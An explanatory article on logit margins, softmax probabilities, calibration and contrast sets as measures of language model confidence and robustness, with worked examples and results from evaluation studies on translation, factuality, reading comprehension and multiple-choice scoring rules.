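# Logit margins and contrast sets as measures of language model confidence and robustness

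## What is a logit margin, and what is a contrast set?

A language model predicts text one piece at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next piece a numerical score, called a logit. A logit margin is the difference between two of these scores, usually the score of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical questions or answers in which small edits change what is correct. Researchers use contrast sets to get wrong answers that are similar enough to the right one to make the comparison demanding. They treat a large margin as a sign that the model's answer is probably right, and that it would stay the same after small changes to the model or the question. These are separate claims, and a large margin alone isn't enough to establish either of them.

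### From logits to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logit of "all" is 1.2, that of "the" is 0.9, that of "your" is 0.1 and that of "that" is −0.5. A logit can be any real number, so these are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For a token a with logit z(a):

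p(a) = exp(z(a)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

The toy logits come out as 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which add up to 1.

The same textbook shows how to get a classification out of such a model. Give it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". The comparison needs less than it seems to. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

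p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a)) / exp(z(b)) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

Taking natural logarithms gives z(a) − z(b) = log(p(a) / p(b)), so the logit margin between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At a margin of 0, the two tokens are equally probable. At a margin of 1, the first is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, and each further unit multiplies the ratio by the same factor.

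Since the denominator cancels, this margin is the same whether the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary or only over the tokens that count as answers. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), for instance, rescales the probabilities of the answer tokens to add up to 1 and takes the largest as the model's confidence. The rescaling raises that probability but doesn't change the margin between any two answers.

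### Four margins

Suppose a question has four possible answers with logits 5.0, 3.8, 2.0 and 1.0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 44.7, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 203.2, so the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.01.

The *top-two margin* is the score of the model's first choice minus that of its second, here 5.0 − 3.8 = 1.2. The odds of the first choice over the second are exp(1.2), or about 3.3 to 1. The calculation doesn't need an answer key, so this is the margin to use when the right answer is unknown. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed decision models, both write it as a difference of log-probabilities, which equals the difference of scores by the identity above.

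Unlike the top-two margin, the *gold margin* requires knowing the correct answer. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute it in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* as the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit among the other tokens. If the first option in the example is correct, the gold margin is 1.2. If the third is correct, it is 2.0 − 5.0 = −3.0, while the top-two margin is still 1.2. The two margins are equal when the model is right. When it is wrong, the gold margin is negative and at least as far from zero as the top-two margin, because the correct answer ranks second at best.

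The *probability margin* is the same kind of gap measured after the softmax, here 0.73 − 0.22 = 0.51. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses it as an estimate of confidence, and Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call it the "top margin". It lies between 0 and 1 when it compares the first choice with the second, and between −1 and 1 when it compares the correct answer with its strongest rival. Converting it into a logit margin requires knowing how much probability the other answers hold. Two answers 1.2 logits apart have a probability margin of 0.54 if they hold all the probability between them, but only 0.05 if they hold a tenth of it and the rest is scattered over other tokens.

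The *margin against all rivals together* sets the answer against the combined weight of its competitors. One adds up the exponentials of the rivals' logits, takes the logarithm of the sum (an operation with the name log-sum-exp) and subtracts the result from the answer's own logit. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, use this margin to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training text. They need to know whether a token from that text still dominates its alternatives, and the margin has an exact connection to that question. Write R for the sum of the rivals' exponentials and q for the answer's share of the probability in the set. Then q = exp(z) / (exp(z) + R) and 1 − q = R / (exp(z) + R), and dividing one by the other gives

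q / (1 − q) = exp(z) / R, so log(q / (1 − q)) = z − log R

The right-hand side is the margin. Since log(q / (1 − q)) increases with q, the margin exceeds log(p / (1 − p)) exactly when the answer holds more than a share p of the set's probability. This threshold is 0 when p is one half. In the example, the margin is 5.0 − log(44.7 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 1.0. The answer holds 73% of the set's probability, so its margin is above the threshold for 70% (0.85) and below the one for 75% (1.10).

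This margin can never exceed the gold margin, and with n rivals it can be lower by as much as log n. The difference hardly matters with three rivals, but it can matter a great deal with a whole vocabulary. For example, a token that leads each of 1,000 equal rivals by 2 logits still has less than 1% of the probability. Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore count only the strongest alternatives at each position. This is safe for their purpose, since a token that has at most a share p of the probability within the smaller set also has at most p across the whole vocabulary. The converse fails because a token may have most of the probability within a small set but very little across the whole vocabulary.

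### What changes a margin

Two simple operations on the four logits show which of these quantities depend on what.

| | Original | 10 added to each logit | Each logit divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5.0, 3.8, 2.0, 1.0 | 15.0, 13.8, 12.0, 11.0 | 2.5, 1.9, 1.0, 0.5 |
| Probabilities | 0.73, 0.22, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.73, 0.22, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.29, 0.12, 0.07 |
| Top-two margin | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
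| Odds, first to second | 3.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Probability margin | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Margin against all rivals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. *MARS* (2026), a method for faster text generation, instead measures decisiveness by the ratio of the top two logits and treats ratios from 0.9 to 1.0 as a weak preference. In the example, the ratio is 3.8 / 5.0 = 0.76. Adding 10 to every logit raises it to 13.8 / 15.0 = 0.92, which counts as a weak preference even though the probabilities are the same, so the measure should be treated with caution. *MARS* defends the ratio on the grounds that probabilities overstate confidence where logits are large, and that the leading logits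 were positive in the models tested. This may make the ratio serviceable within one model, but it still depends on an offset that does not affect the probabilities.

Setting the temperature means dividing every logit by the same number. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the top-two margin is divided by the temperature. The margin against all rivals combined doesn't change in proportion. For the first answer, it is near zero at a temperature of 2 and about −0.5 at 4, where that answer is still more likely than any other single answer but less likely than the others combined. Temperature is also the simplest reason a margin of 1.2 may not mean the same thing in two different models.

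Near a probability of 1, large differences in margin barely change the probability. With two answers, a margin of 5 gives the leading answer a probability of 0.993, and a margin of 10 gives it 0.99995. These probabilities look the same on most charts, but the odds are 148 to 1 and 22,000 to 1. Di Gennaro and colleagues put a training penalty on the margin because a penalty on a dominant token's probability hardly responds even to a large change in the token's lead.

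### Input contrast sets and answer contrast sets

The name "contrast set" covers two constructions that give a margin different work to do.

In an *input contrast set*, the edits are made to the question. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of two chow dogs face to face, paired with a sentence describing it. The model must judge whether the sentence is true or false, and the correct answer is "true". Replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes the correct answer "false". The model scores the same two answers both times, and the margin between "true" and "false" should change sign. Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent only if it answers every member of the set correctly, which means its gold margin must be positive on each one. They distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples,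 in which the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct answer.

An *answer contrast set* keeps the question fixed and edits the answer. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) pairs correct German translations with copies that contain one deliberate error. For an English sentence saying that the timing is uncertain, the correct translation contains "unsicher", and the altered copy drops the prefix to leave "sicher", which means "certain". The system passes if it scores the correct version higher. Where there are several altered versions, *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) counts a success only if the correct sentence outscores all of them, which again means a positive gold margin. This margin depends on which alternatives the researcher included, so an answer can outscore everything else in its contrast set while another token in the vocabulary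 scores higher.

The model did not write either sentence in Sennrich's pairs, so researchers score them by teacher forcing. At each position, they feed the model the given text so far, even if the model would have written something else, and record the score of the next given token. This yields a logit directly for a one-token answer, but for a longer answer researchers add up the tokens' log-probabilities and have to decide how to handle differences in length.

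### Preference, confidence and robustness

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, scores "Sydney" 8 logits above "Canberra". Its preference for "Sydney" is strong, with odds of about 3,000 to 1, and the answer would probably be hard to change, but it is wrong. Strength of preference, correctness and robustness are therefore separate judgements, even when all three are based on the same margin.

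The logit margin measures preference by construction. Its sign shows which answer scores higher, and its size shows by how much. Fan and colleagues describe their gold margins as token preference and explicitly not as calibrated confidence.

*Confidence*, in the sense that matters for trusting an answer, is the chance that the answer is right. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from preference. A large difference between two answer logits shows that the model strongly favours one answer, but the score behind it could partly reflect considerations irrelevant to the question. Inferring confidence from preference requires evidence about how often the model is right, which researchers usually summarise in two ways.

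Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the usual formal condition that, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct, for every p from 0 to 1. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, sorts answers into bins by confidence (ten of them in *Sirius-Tiamat*) and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The softmax does not guarantee a small gap. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration in the networks of its day had worsened even as their error rates fell. It recommended temperature scaling as the simplest remedy, which divides all the logits by a single temperature chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration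 of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy.

For two answers, the corrected confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the margin's size and T is the temperature. Kumaran and colleagues use this form. A margin of 1.2 then means 77% confidence at a temperature of 1 and 65% at a temperature of 2. Determining which figure is correct requires a record of right and wrong answers, not just the margin.

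The other summary is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the positive cases are correct answers, AUROC measures how well the margin separates right answers from wrong ones. When Kumaran and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B compare the contrast of two image patches, the margin's AUROC reached 0.907, so a random correct answer had a larger margin than a random wrong one about 91% of the time. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5, for example if it reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling can repair calibration but cannot improve AUROC, because it preserves the order of the margins. Kumaran and colleagues point out that even good results on both measures do not establish what the score represents,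 because a crude preference signal can also track correctness.

*Robustness* is resistance to change, whether or not the answer is correct. A flip is a change in the model's chosen answer after someone alters the question, the conversation or the model's numerical precision. Felicio states that in compressed models, the runner-up overtakes the leading answer when a disturbance reduces the gap between their logits by more than the margin. With a margin of 1.2, raising both logits by 2 leaves the answer unchanged, but lowering the leader by 0.6 and raising the runner-up by 0.7 flips it. (A third answer may also overtake them both.) The margin therefore measures how large a shift a flip requires, not how large a shift a given disturbance will produce. Confidence can change while robustness stays the same. Dividing the logits by 2, as a temperature of 2 does, lowers the leader's probability and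 halves the margin. It also halves any shift that a change in the model's weights produces, so the same answers flip as before.

The number of flips also depends on how a flip is defined. *Sirius-Tiamat* and Felicio count every change of first choice. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between correct and incorrect answers, and they estimate that including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%.

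## How are the alternative answers chosen?

A gold margin depends on which alternatives the correct answer is compared with. If the only alternative to "Canberra" is "Tuesday", almost every model will produce a large positive margin, whether or not it has learned any Australian geography. A useful alternative is wrong for one known reason and otherwise as good as the correct answer. Researchers have tried to make such comparisons with answer contrast sets and input contrast sets.

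### Editing the answer

Sennrich built his translation pairs in 2016 from 22,191 sentences in the English–German test sets of WMT, a yearly translation competition. He used simple rules to create about 97,000 altered translations, each with one error. Random guessing would pick the correct translation in 50% of the pairs.

| Error | What the rule does | Pairs | Top WMT system of 2016 | Human ceiling |
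|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase agreement | Changes the gender of an article | 21,813 | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Switches the verb between singular and plural | 35,105 | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Verb particle | Swaps in a particle never seen with that verb in the training data | 2,450 | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| Polarity, negation added | Adds "nicht" or "un-", or turns "ein" into "kein" | 22,760 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
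| Polarity, negation removed | Does the reverse | 4,043 | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| Names | Swaps two neighbouring letters in a name absent from the training data | 3,490 | 96.4% | 99.0% |

Sennrich estimated the human ceiling by taking 20 pairs of each type that the best system had failed and trying to pick the correct version by hand. This was not always possible, because some human translations contained mistakes and some English sentences were ambiguous.

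Testing one type of error at a time revealed differences that an overall quality score did not. Sennrich trained three translation systems with similar scores on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation. The two that wrote German letter by letter were better at unfamiliar names (98.6% and 98.3%, against 96.1% for the system that wrote in larger pieces). They were worse at making a verb agree with its subject when more than 15 words separated the two (85.2% and 82.3%, against 90.7%).

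Removed negations were the hardest errors to detect, especially a missing "un-", on which even the top system scored only 88.4%. One plausible reason is that affirmative sentences are more common. A general bias toward affirmative text would help a system detect an added "not" but make it more likely to miss a deleted one.

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to facts. Its method, FACTOR, gives the model the start of a document and compares four possible next sentences, the original and three false variants. The model passes if the original has the highest log-probability per token. The variants are made with five types of edit. In one original sentence, a man named Donne finishes his term and becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. An entity error gives him a different office, and a predicate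 error has him decline the post. A circumstance error changes the year to 1987. A coreference error changes "he" to "she", and a link error puts the appointment before the end of his term.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote the false variants. It had to list its planned changes before writing each sentence, which kept the edits small. A second model estimated the probability that each variant contradicted the original, and in most cases Muhlgay and colleagues kept only variants above 60%. They then discarded clumsy variants, using a small GPT-2 model to find those whose log-probability per token was more than 0.2 below the original's. In samples they checked by hand, about 98% of the variants were false and at least 94% were fluent.

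The best scores were 58.0% on Wikipedia text, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers, compared with 25% for guessing. These scores are dated because the largest model tested was OPT-66B, from 2022. The comparison between models is still useful because it shows that a model can be better at predicting text overall but worse at preferring true statements to similar false ones. GPT-J-6B predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than OPT-66B (a perplexity of 7.4 against 7.6, where lower is better), but it chose the true sentence less often (53.5% of the time against 57.7%).

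### Editing the question

Gardner and colleagues edited inputs because ordinary test sets contain patterns that a model can exploit. In DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the most common answer to "how many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. A small edit keeps most of the wording but changes the correct answer, so a model that relies on the pattern will answer incorrectly.

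They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On DROP, the model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited questions. Its consistency, the share of sets in which it answered every question correctly, including the original, was 39.0%. On IMDb, where models label film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%.

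On IMDb, the model mislabelled 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These rates add up to 22.0%, and 22.2% of the pairs contained at least one error, so the two kinds of error almost never occurred in the same pair. With only two labels, a model that gets one review in a pair right and the other wrong has given both the same label. The margin between "positive" and "negative" therefore kept its sign when it should have changed.

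The model's scores may have fallen because the edited questions were harder. To check this, members of Gardner and colleagues' team who had not written the edits answered the questions for four of the datasets. Human accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9% on IMDb, and the largest fall was 6.8 points, on the reading test Quoref. DROP was not among the four, and some of its edits added a step of reasoning. But in a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, the model scored 67.5 on those with an added step, 53.2 where the edit inverted the meaning and 47.3 where it reordered events. Extra steps are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the model's fall on DROP.

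Consistency scores are hard to compare across datasets because they depend on the size of the contrast sets. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with errors falling at random, would get every question right in 81% of pairs but only 66% of sets of four.

Later models improved unevenly. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-11B, a Google model from 2022, on most of these contrast sets. Consistency rose considerably on IMDb, Quoref and two other datasets, but stayed low on all but IMDb. On DROP and the yes/no test BoolQ, it did not rise in line with the ordinary scores. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. Flan-T5 had an advantage because its training data included the training sets for these tasks. The best model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned themselves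 reached 95.7% on the edited IMDb reviews, so that set had become easy by 2023. These results do not show how the models of 2026 would do.

### Who writes the edits

Experts, usually the dataset's creators, wrote the edits for Gardner and colleagues. Each edit usually took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take about 17 to 50 hours. The experts worked without looking at model outputs, since seeing a model's answers tends to bias the edits towards that model's particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could replace the experts, because a program that reliably changes the correct answer would often need to be able to do the task already.

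*Rules* take less work, and *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a formal grammar of English to rewrite sentences automatically. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). One rule adds "may" to the first sentence, as in "Alice may be driving a car", and sets the correct label to "neutral". On these pairs, the accuracy of the model RoBERTa-large fell from 90.9% to 15.1%. But when three experts checked 100 altered pairs, they agreed with only 76% of the labels that a rule had changed. For example, one rule assumes that events at different times cannot contradict each other, but "Alice died" does contradict "Alice will be eating".

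Wrong labels alone cannot explain a fall to 15%, because a perfect model would still match about 76% of the labels. But they do cast doubt on the remedy Li and colleagues tried, which was to add rule-made examples to the training data. RoBERTa then scored 99.1% on the "may" pairs. Unless the rule for "may" is much more accurate than the others, the model had probably learned to follow it, including its mistakes.

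*Language models* can write edits that no simple rule covers, as in FACTOR and in the perturbed answers of TOFU, a benchmark for testing whether a model has forgotten its training data. The risk is that the model used to write or filter the alternatives biases the set. For FACTOR, Muhlgay and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models on alternatives that had already passed a GPT-2 filter. The filter removed variants that GPT-2 scored as much less probable than the original, so those that remained may be unusually hard for GPT-2 models. It also kept any variants that were more probable than the original, so some false sentences may score higher than the true one because their wording is more ordinary.

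*The tested model itself* can supply the alternatives. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) generate them with beam search, which builds answers token by token and keeps several of the most probable ones at each step. They then ask the model separately how confident it is that each answer is correct. This measures stated confidence, not a logit margin, but the choice of alternatives matters in the same way. In their example, a model gives 60% confidence that a person was born in 1980 and 60% that the person was born in 1990. Both answers cannot be right, so they divide each figure by the total when the total exceeds 100%, which leaves 50% for each.

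Dividing an answer's confidence by the total across answers only makes sense if the answers exclude one another. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 80% and "the city of Canberra" 80%. Dividing by their sum lowers the confidence in "Canberra" to 50%, even though the two answers agree. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore use another model to reduce the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or do not contradict the original answer. Without this weighting, the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on trivia questions rose from 0.171 to 0.358, and its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.778. A logit margin would have the same problem, since a correct answer may have a margin near zero, or even a negative one, against its own paraphrase. Self-generated alternatives also differ from model to model, so the same margin in two models may be measured against alternatives of very different quality.

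### How close and how many

An alternative can be close to the original in wording or in meaning. FACTOR controls the wording. Its false sentences for Wikipedia differ from the originals by an average edit distance of 2.3, but this does not guarantee that they are close in meaning. For example, in a sentence about Nauru's chief justice, changing 1985 to either 1987 or 1385 replaces a single digit. A model can reject 1385 with only very rough knowledge of the period, but it must have learned the date to reject 1987.

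The score expected from guessing depends on the number of alternatives. Guessing between two translations is right half the time, and guessing among four sentences is right a quarter of the time. The 58% on FACTOR and the 93% on Sennrich's removed negations therefore can't be compared directly. More and closer alternatives also tend to make the gold margin smaller, which is one reason margins are hard to compare between tasks.

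### Clues and alternatives that are still true

A false alternative is a poor test if a model can reject it without knowing the fact in question. Muhlgay and colleagues describe a couple who married in 2010 and divorced in 2017. Changing 2017 to 2009 puts the divorce before the marriage, so a model can reject the sentence without knowing anything about the couple. In their hand-checked samples, between 13% and 16% of the false sentences were not self-consistent.

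In multiple-choice tests, the options alone can contain clues to the answer. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found that models often did better than guessing when they saw only the options. To remove this advantage, they paired existing questions and gave both the same two options, with each option correct for one question. In one pair, the first question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, the second asks what increases moisture, and the options are "the sun" and "rain". A model that ignores the question will choose the same option both times and get one of the two right.

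The design is useful for margins too. Suppose a model's scores contain a fixed bias b towards "the sun", whatever the question. The bias adds b to the gold margin where "the sun" is correct and subtracts b where "rain" is correct, so it cancels when the two margins are averaged.

Balepur and Rudinger found 820 suitable questions in a collection of 7,611. Using only existing options helped them avoid implausible pairs, such as a ratio and a whole number. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on the new set as on the original test (a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the prompt, where 1 means an identical order). They conclude that models do not reach the top of the ranking by exploiting clues. That seems right, but the ranking would also stay the same if all the models used clues to a similar degree, so the result is better evidence about differences between models than about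 how much any one model relies on clues.

Stock phrases such as "None of these" introduce another bias. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, replaced options in four multiple-choice tests and measured the accuracy of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When "None of these" replaced a wrong option, most models did slightly better on three of the tests. When it replaced the correct option, and so became the correct answer, accuracy on those three fell sharply. On the fourth test, MUSR, both effects were reversed. Kodavali and Singh report that models tend to choose such phrases when a question has only two or three options. If models generally avoided "None of these" on three tests and favoured it on the fourth, that would produce this pattern regardless of what they had learned about the subjects. Some of the small improvement may also come from removing a wrong option that had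 competed with the correct one.

A more serious problem is that the edited answer may still be true, or at least defensible. If a question asks for the most likely explanation and "None of these" replaces the best option, the second-best may now be a reasonable choice. A negative margin is then not evidence of a mistake. Someone has to check the answers to find these cases, because they cannot be identified from the scores alone.

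### One question, three edits

Take the question "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon, and when?" and the answer "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, in 1969."

| Edit | Altered answer | What the comparison tests | How a model could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Buzz Aldrin was the first person to walk on the Moon, in 1969." | Whether the model prefers Armstrong to a man on the same mission | "Armstrong" may be the more common name in text about the Moon |
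| Date | "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, in 1971." | Whether the model links the landing to its year | 1969 may be the more common year in text about astronauts |
| Negation | "Neil Armstrong was not the first person to walk on the Moon, in 1969." | Whether the model distinguishes the claim from its denial | People rarely answer a "who" question with a denial |

Whether the name edit produces a false answer depends on the exact wording. If the answer had been "Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969", replacing Armstrong's name with Aldrin's would have produced another true sentence. The choice of name also affects how difficult the comparison is, since Marie Curie would be much easier to reject than Aldrin.

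The date edit is a narrower test than the name edit. Under teacher forcing, the model scores the year with "Neil Armstrong" already in context. Everything before the year is the same in both versions and cancels out of the margin, so the comparison tests recall of the date given the right name. The name edit comes at the beginning, so it also changes the scores of later words. After "Buzz Aldrin was the", for example, "second" becomes more likely and "first" less likely.

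Tests that add "not" to a true answer should also be paired with tests that remove it. If the true answer is "Buzz Aldrin was not the first person to walk on the Moon", removing "not" makes it false. A model that prefers affirmative sentences would pass the tests that add "not" and fail the ones that remove it. Sennrich's results suggest that the difference between adding and removing "not" matters in practice, since the top system detected 98.7% of the added negations but only 92.7% of the removed ones.

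### Why passing does not prove the absence of a fault

A model could pass all of these comparisons and still give a higher score to a sentence that puts Armstrong on Mars than to the true answer. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a model makes mistakes close to a particular question, but passing it doesn't prove that the model is right everywhere nearby, because nobody can write down every possible edit.

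The gold margin has the same asymmetry, because it compares the correct answer only with the highest-scoring wrong one. Adding another wrong answer can't lower that highest score, so the margin can only fall or stay the same. A margin that is negative against three alternatives stays negative when more are added, but a positive margin may become negative. Similarly, adding a question to a contrast set can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so measured consistency is an upper limit on what a more complete set would give.

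A model's failure on an edited example is evidence of a fault in the model only if the edit is sound. On Quoref, the model scored 15.1 points lower on the edited questions, but people also scored 6.8 points lower, so part of the model's drop may be due to harder or noisier questions. On IMDb, the model's score dropped 9.6 points while people's dropped only 0.4, which is much stronger evidence of a fault in the model.

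A model that rejects hundreds of wrong dates will probably reject the next one made in the same way, but this is weak evidence about how it handles negations or names. Gardner and colleagues give an example from grammar. A parser of a design that had scored 95.7% on a standard test had to decide which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase belongs to "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each sentence, because it usually chose the same word whatever came after "with".

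## How is a margin computed for answers of several tokens?

When an answer has several tokens, their scores must be combined into one score, and the choice between reasonable ways of combining them can change which answer scores highest.

Teacher forcing gives a list of log-probabilities for each answer, one per token. To compute a margin, we turn each list into one score and subtract one score from the other. The obvious score is the sum of the log-probabilities. This sum is the log-probability of the whole answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it.

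Raw logits will not do here. Once two answers diverge, their tokens follow different texts, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel.

### Four scores for the same two answers

Suppose a weak model has to answer "What is the capital of the United States?" The correct answer, "Washington, D.C.", has six tokens, with invented log-probabilities of −3.0, −1.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.5. The wrong answer, "New York City", has three tokens, with invented log-probabilities of −2.8, −0.2 and −1.5.

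| Score | "Washington, D.C." | "New York City" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −6.0 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean per token | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| First differing token | −3.0 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Total, minus the total without the question | −6.0 − (−12.0) = 6.0 | −4.5 − (−9.0) = 4.5 | +1.5 |

The *total* is the easiest to interpret, because a margin of 1.5 means the model is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as likely to produce "New York City" as "Washington, D.C." But a log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total, and totals therefore tend to favour short answers.

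The *mean per token* is the usual form of length normalisation. It removes the penalty for length but rewards predictable words. After "Washington," the remaining four tokens are almost automatic, and their average of −0.35 pulls up the mean for the whole answer. If the correct answer were just "Washington", its total would be −3.0, which beats "New York City" by 1.5, and its mean would also be −3.0, which loses by 1.5. Dropping "D.C." reverses both results without changing the meaning. (Without a token to mark the end of the answer, the score for "Washington" also covers every longer answer that begins with it.)

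The margin at the *first differing token* is a true logit margin because both tokens follow the same text. Answer length doesn't affect it. It suits answers that differ in one token, such as a year. It is less suitable here because "New" could also begin "New Delhi", and the margin ignores everything after the first word. Typical margins also vary with the type of token, so this score is hard to compare between questions.

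The last row corrects for how likely each answer is without the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this score domain conditional pointwise mutual information in *Surface Form Competition*. It is the answer's log-probability after the question minus its log-probability after a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:", so it measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. In the example, the question makes "Washington, D.C." about 400 times as likely as the neutral prompt does, and "New York City" only about 90 times as likely, so the correct answer scores higher.

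### Competition between wordings

Holtzman and colleagues designed this correction for a problem that length normalisation doesn't directly address. A language model spreads probability over every possible string, not just the listed options. One of their questions is what a human should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but the model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Another option, "puddle", can then outscore "whirlpool bath" even if the model gives more probability to baths in general than to puddles.

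Rewording an answer can greatly change its log-probability. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave the ending "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second ending is an equally good explanation, but the model rated it about 55 times less likely. A margin against a fixed wrong answer would therefore shift by about 4 depending on which wording the researcher chose.

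Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 16 test sets. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model, in per cent:

| Test | Total | Mean per token | Corrected for likelihood without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
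| HellaSwag (endings to passages) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The corrected score was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16, but no rule was best on all of them, and the gaps are large. On HellaSwag, switching from the mean to the corrected score lowers accuracy by almost 24 points with no change to the model. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd regardless of what comes before them. The correction discards that information, because an odd ending is also unlikely without the passage. In ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, which the correction penalises for being common.

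One proposed reason why length normalisation often works is that it partly corrects for how unlikely an answer is without the question. If all tokens were about equally common, an answer's length would roughly indicate how unlikely it is.

Whether competition between wordings explains the correction's success is less clear. To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions, so that the model scored one fixed ending ("the bar closed") after each possible cause. If competition had been making the totals less accurate, their accuracy should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). Holtzman and colleagues still conclude that competition was the main cause. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the improvement, but the results only weakly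 support this explanation.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on the effect of competition. Competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability outside the options is smaller than the probability margin between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

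This test needs probabilities, not just a logit margin. If the two options have probabilities of 0.055 and 0.035, their log-probability margin is still about 0.45, but the remaining 0.91 of the probability could easily reverse their order.

Listing the options in the prompt largely removes the problem. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices on all three datasets. But for two models trained only to predict text, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, accuracy tended to fall as the options gained probability. The correction for likelihood without the question helped when the prompt left out the options, but it generally hurt the strongest models when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend lettered options and no correction for instruction-tuned models.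 Although the models date from 2020 to 2022, the reason for using letters still holds. A letter is a single token, so neither length nor wording affects the comparison.

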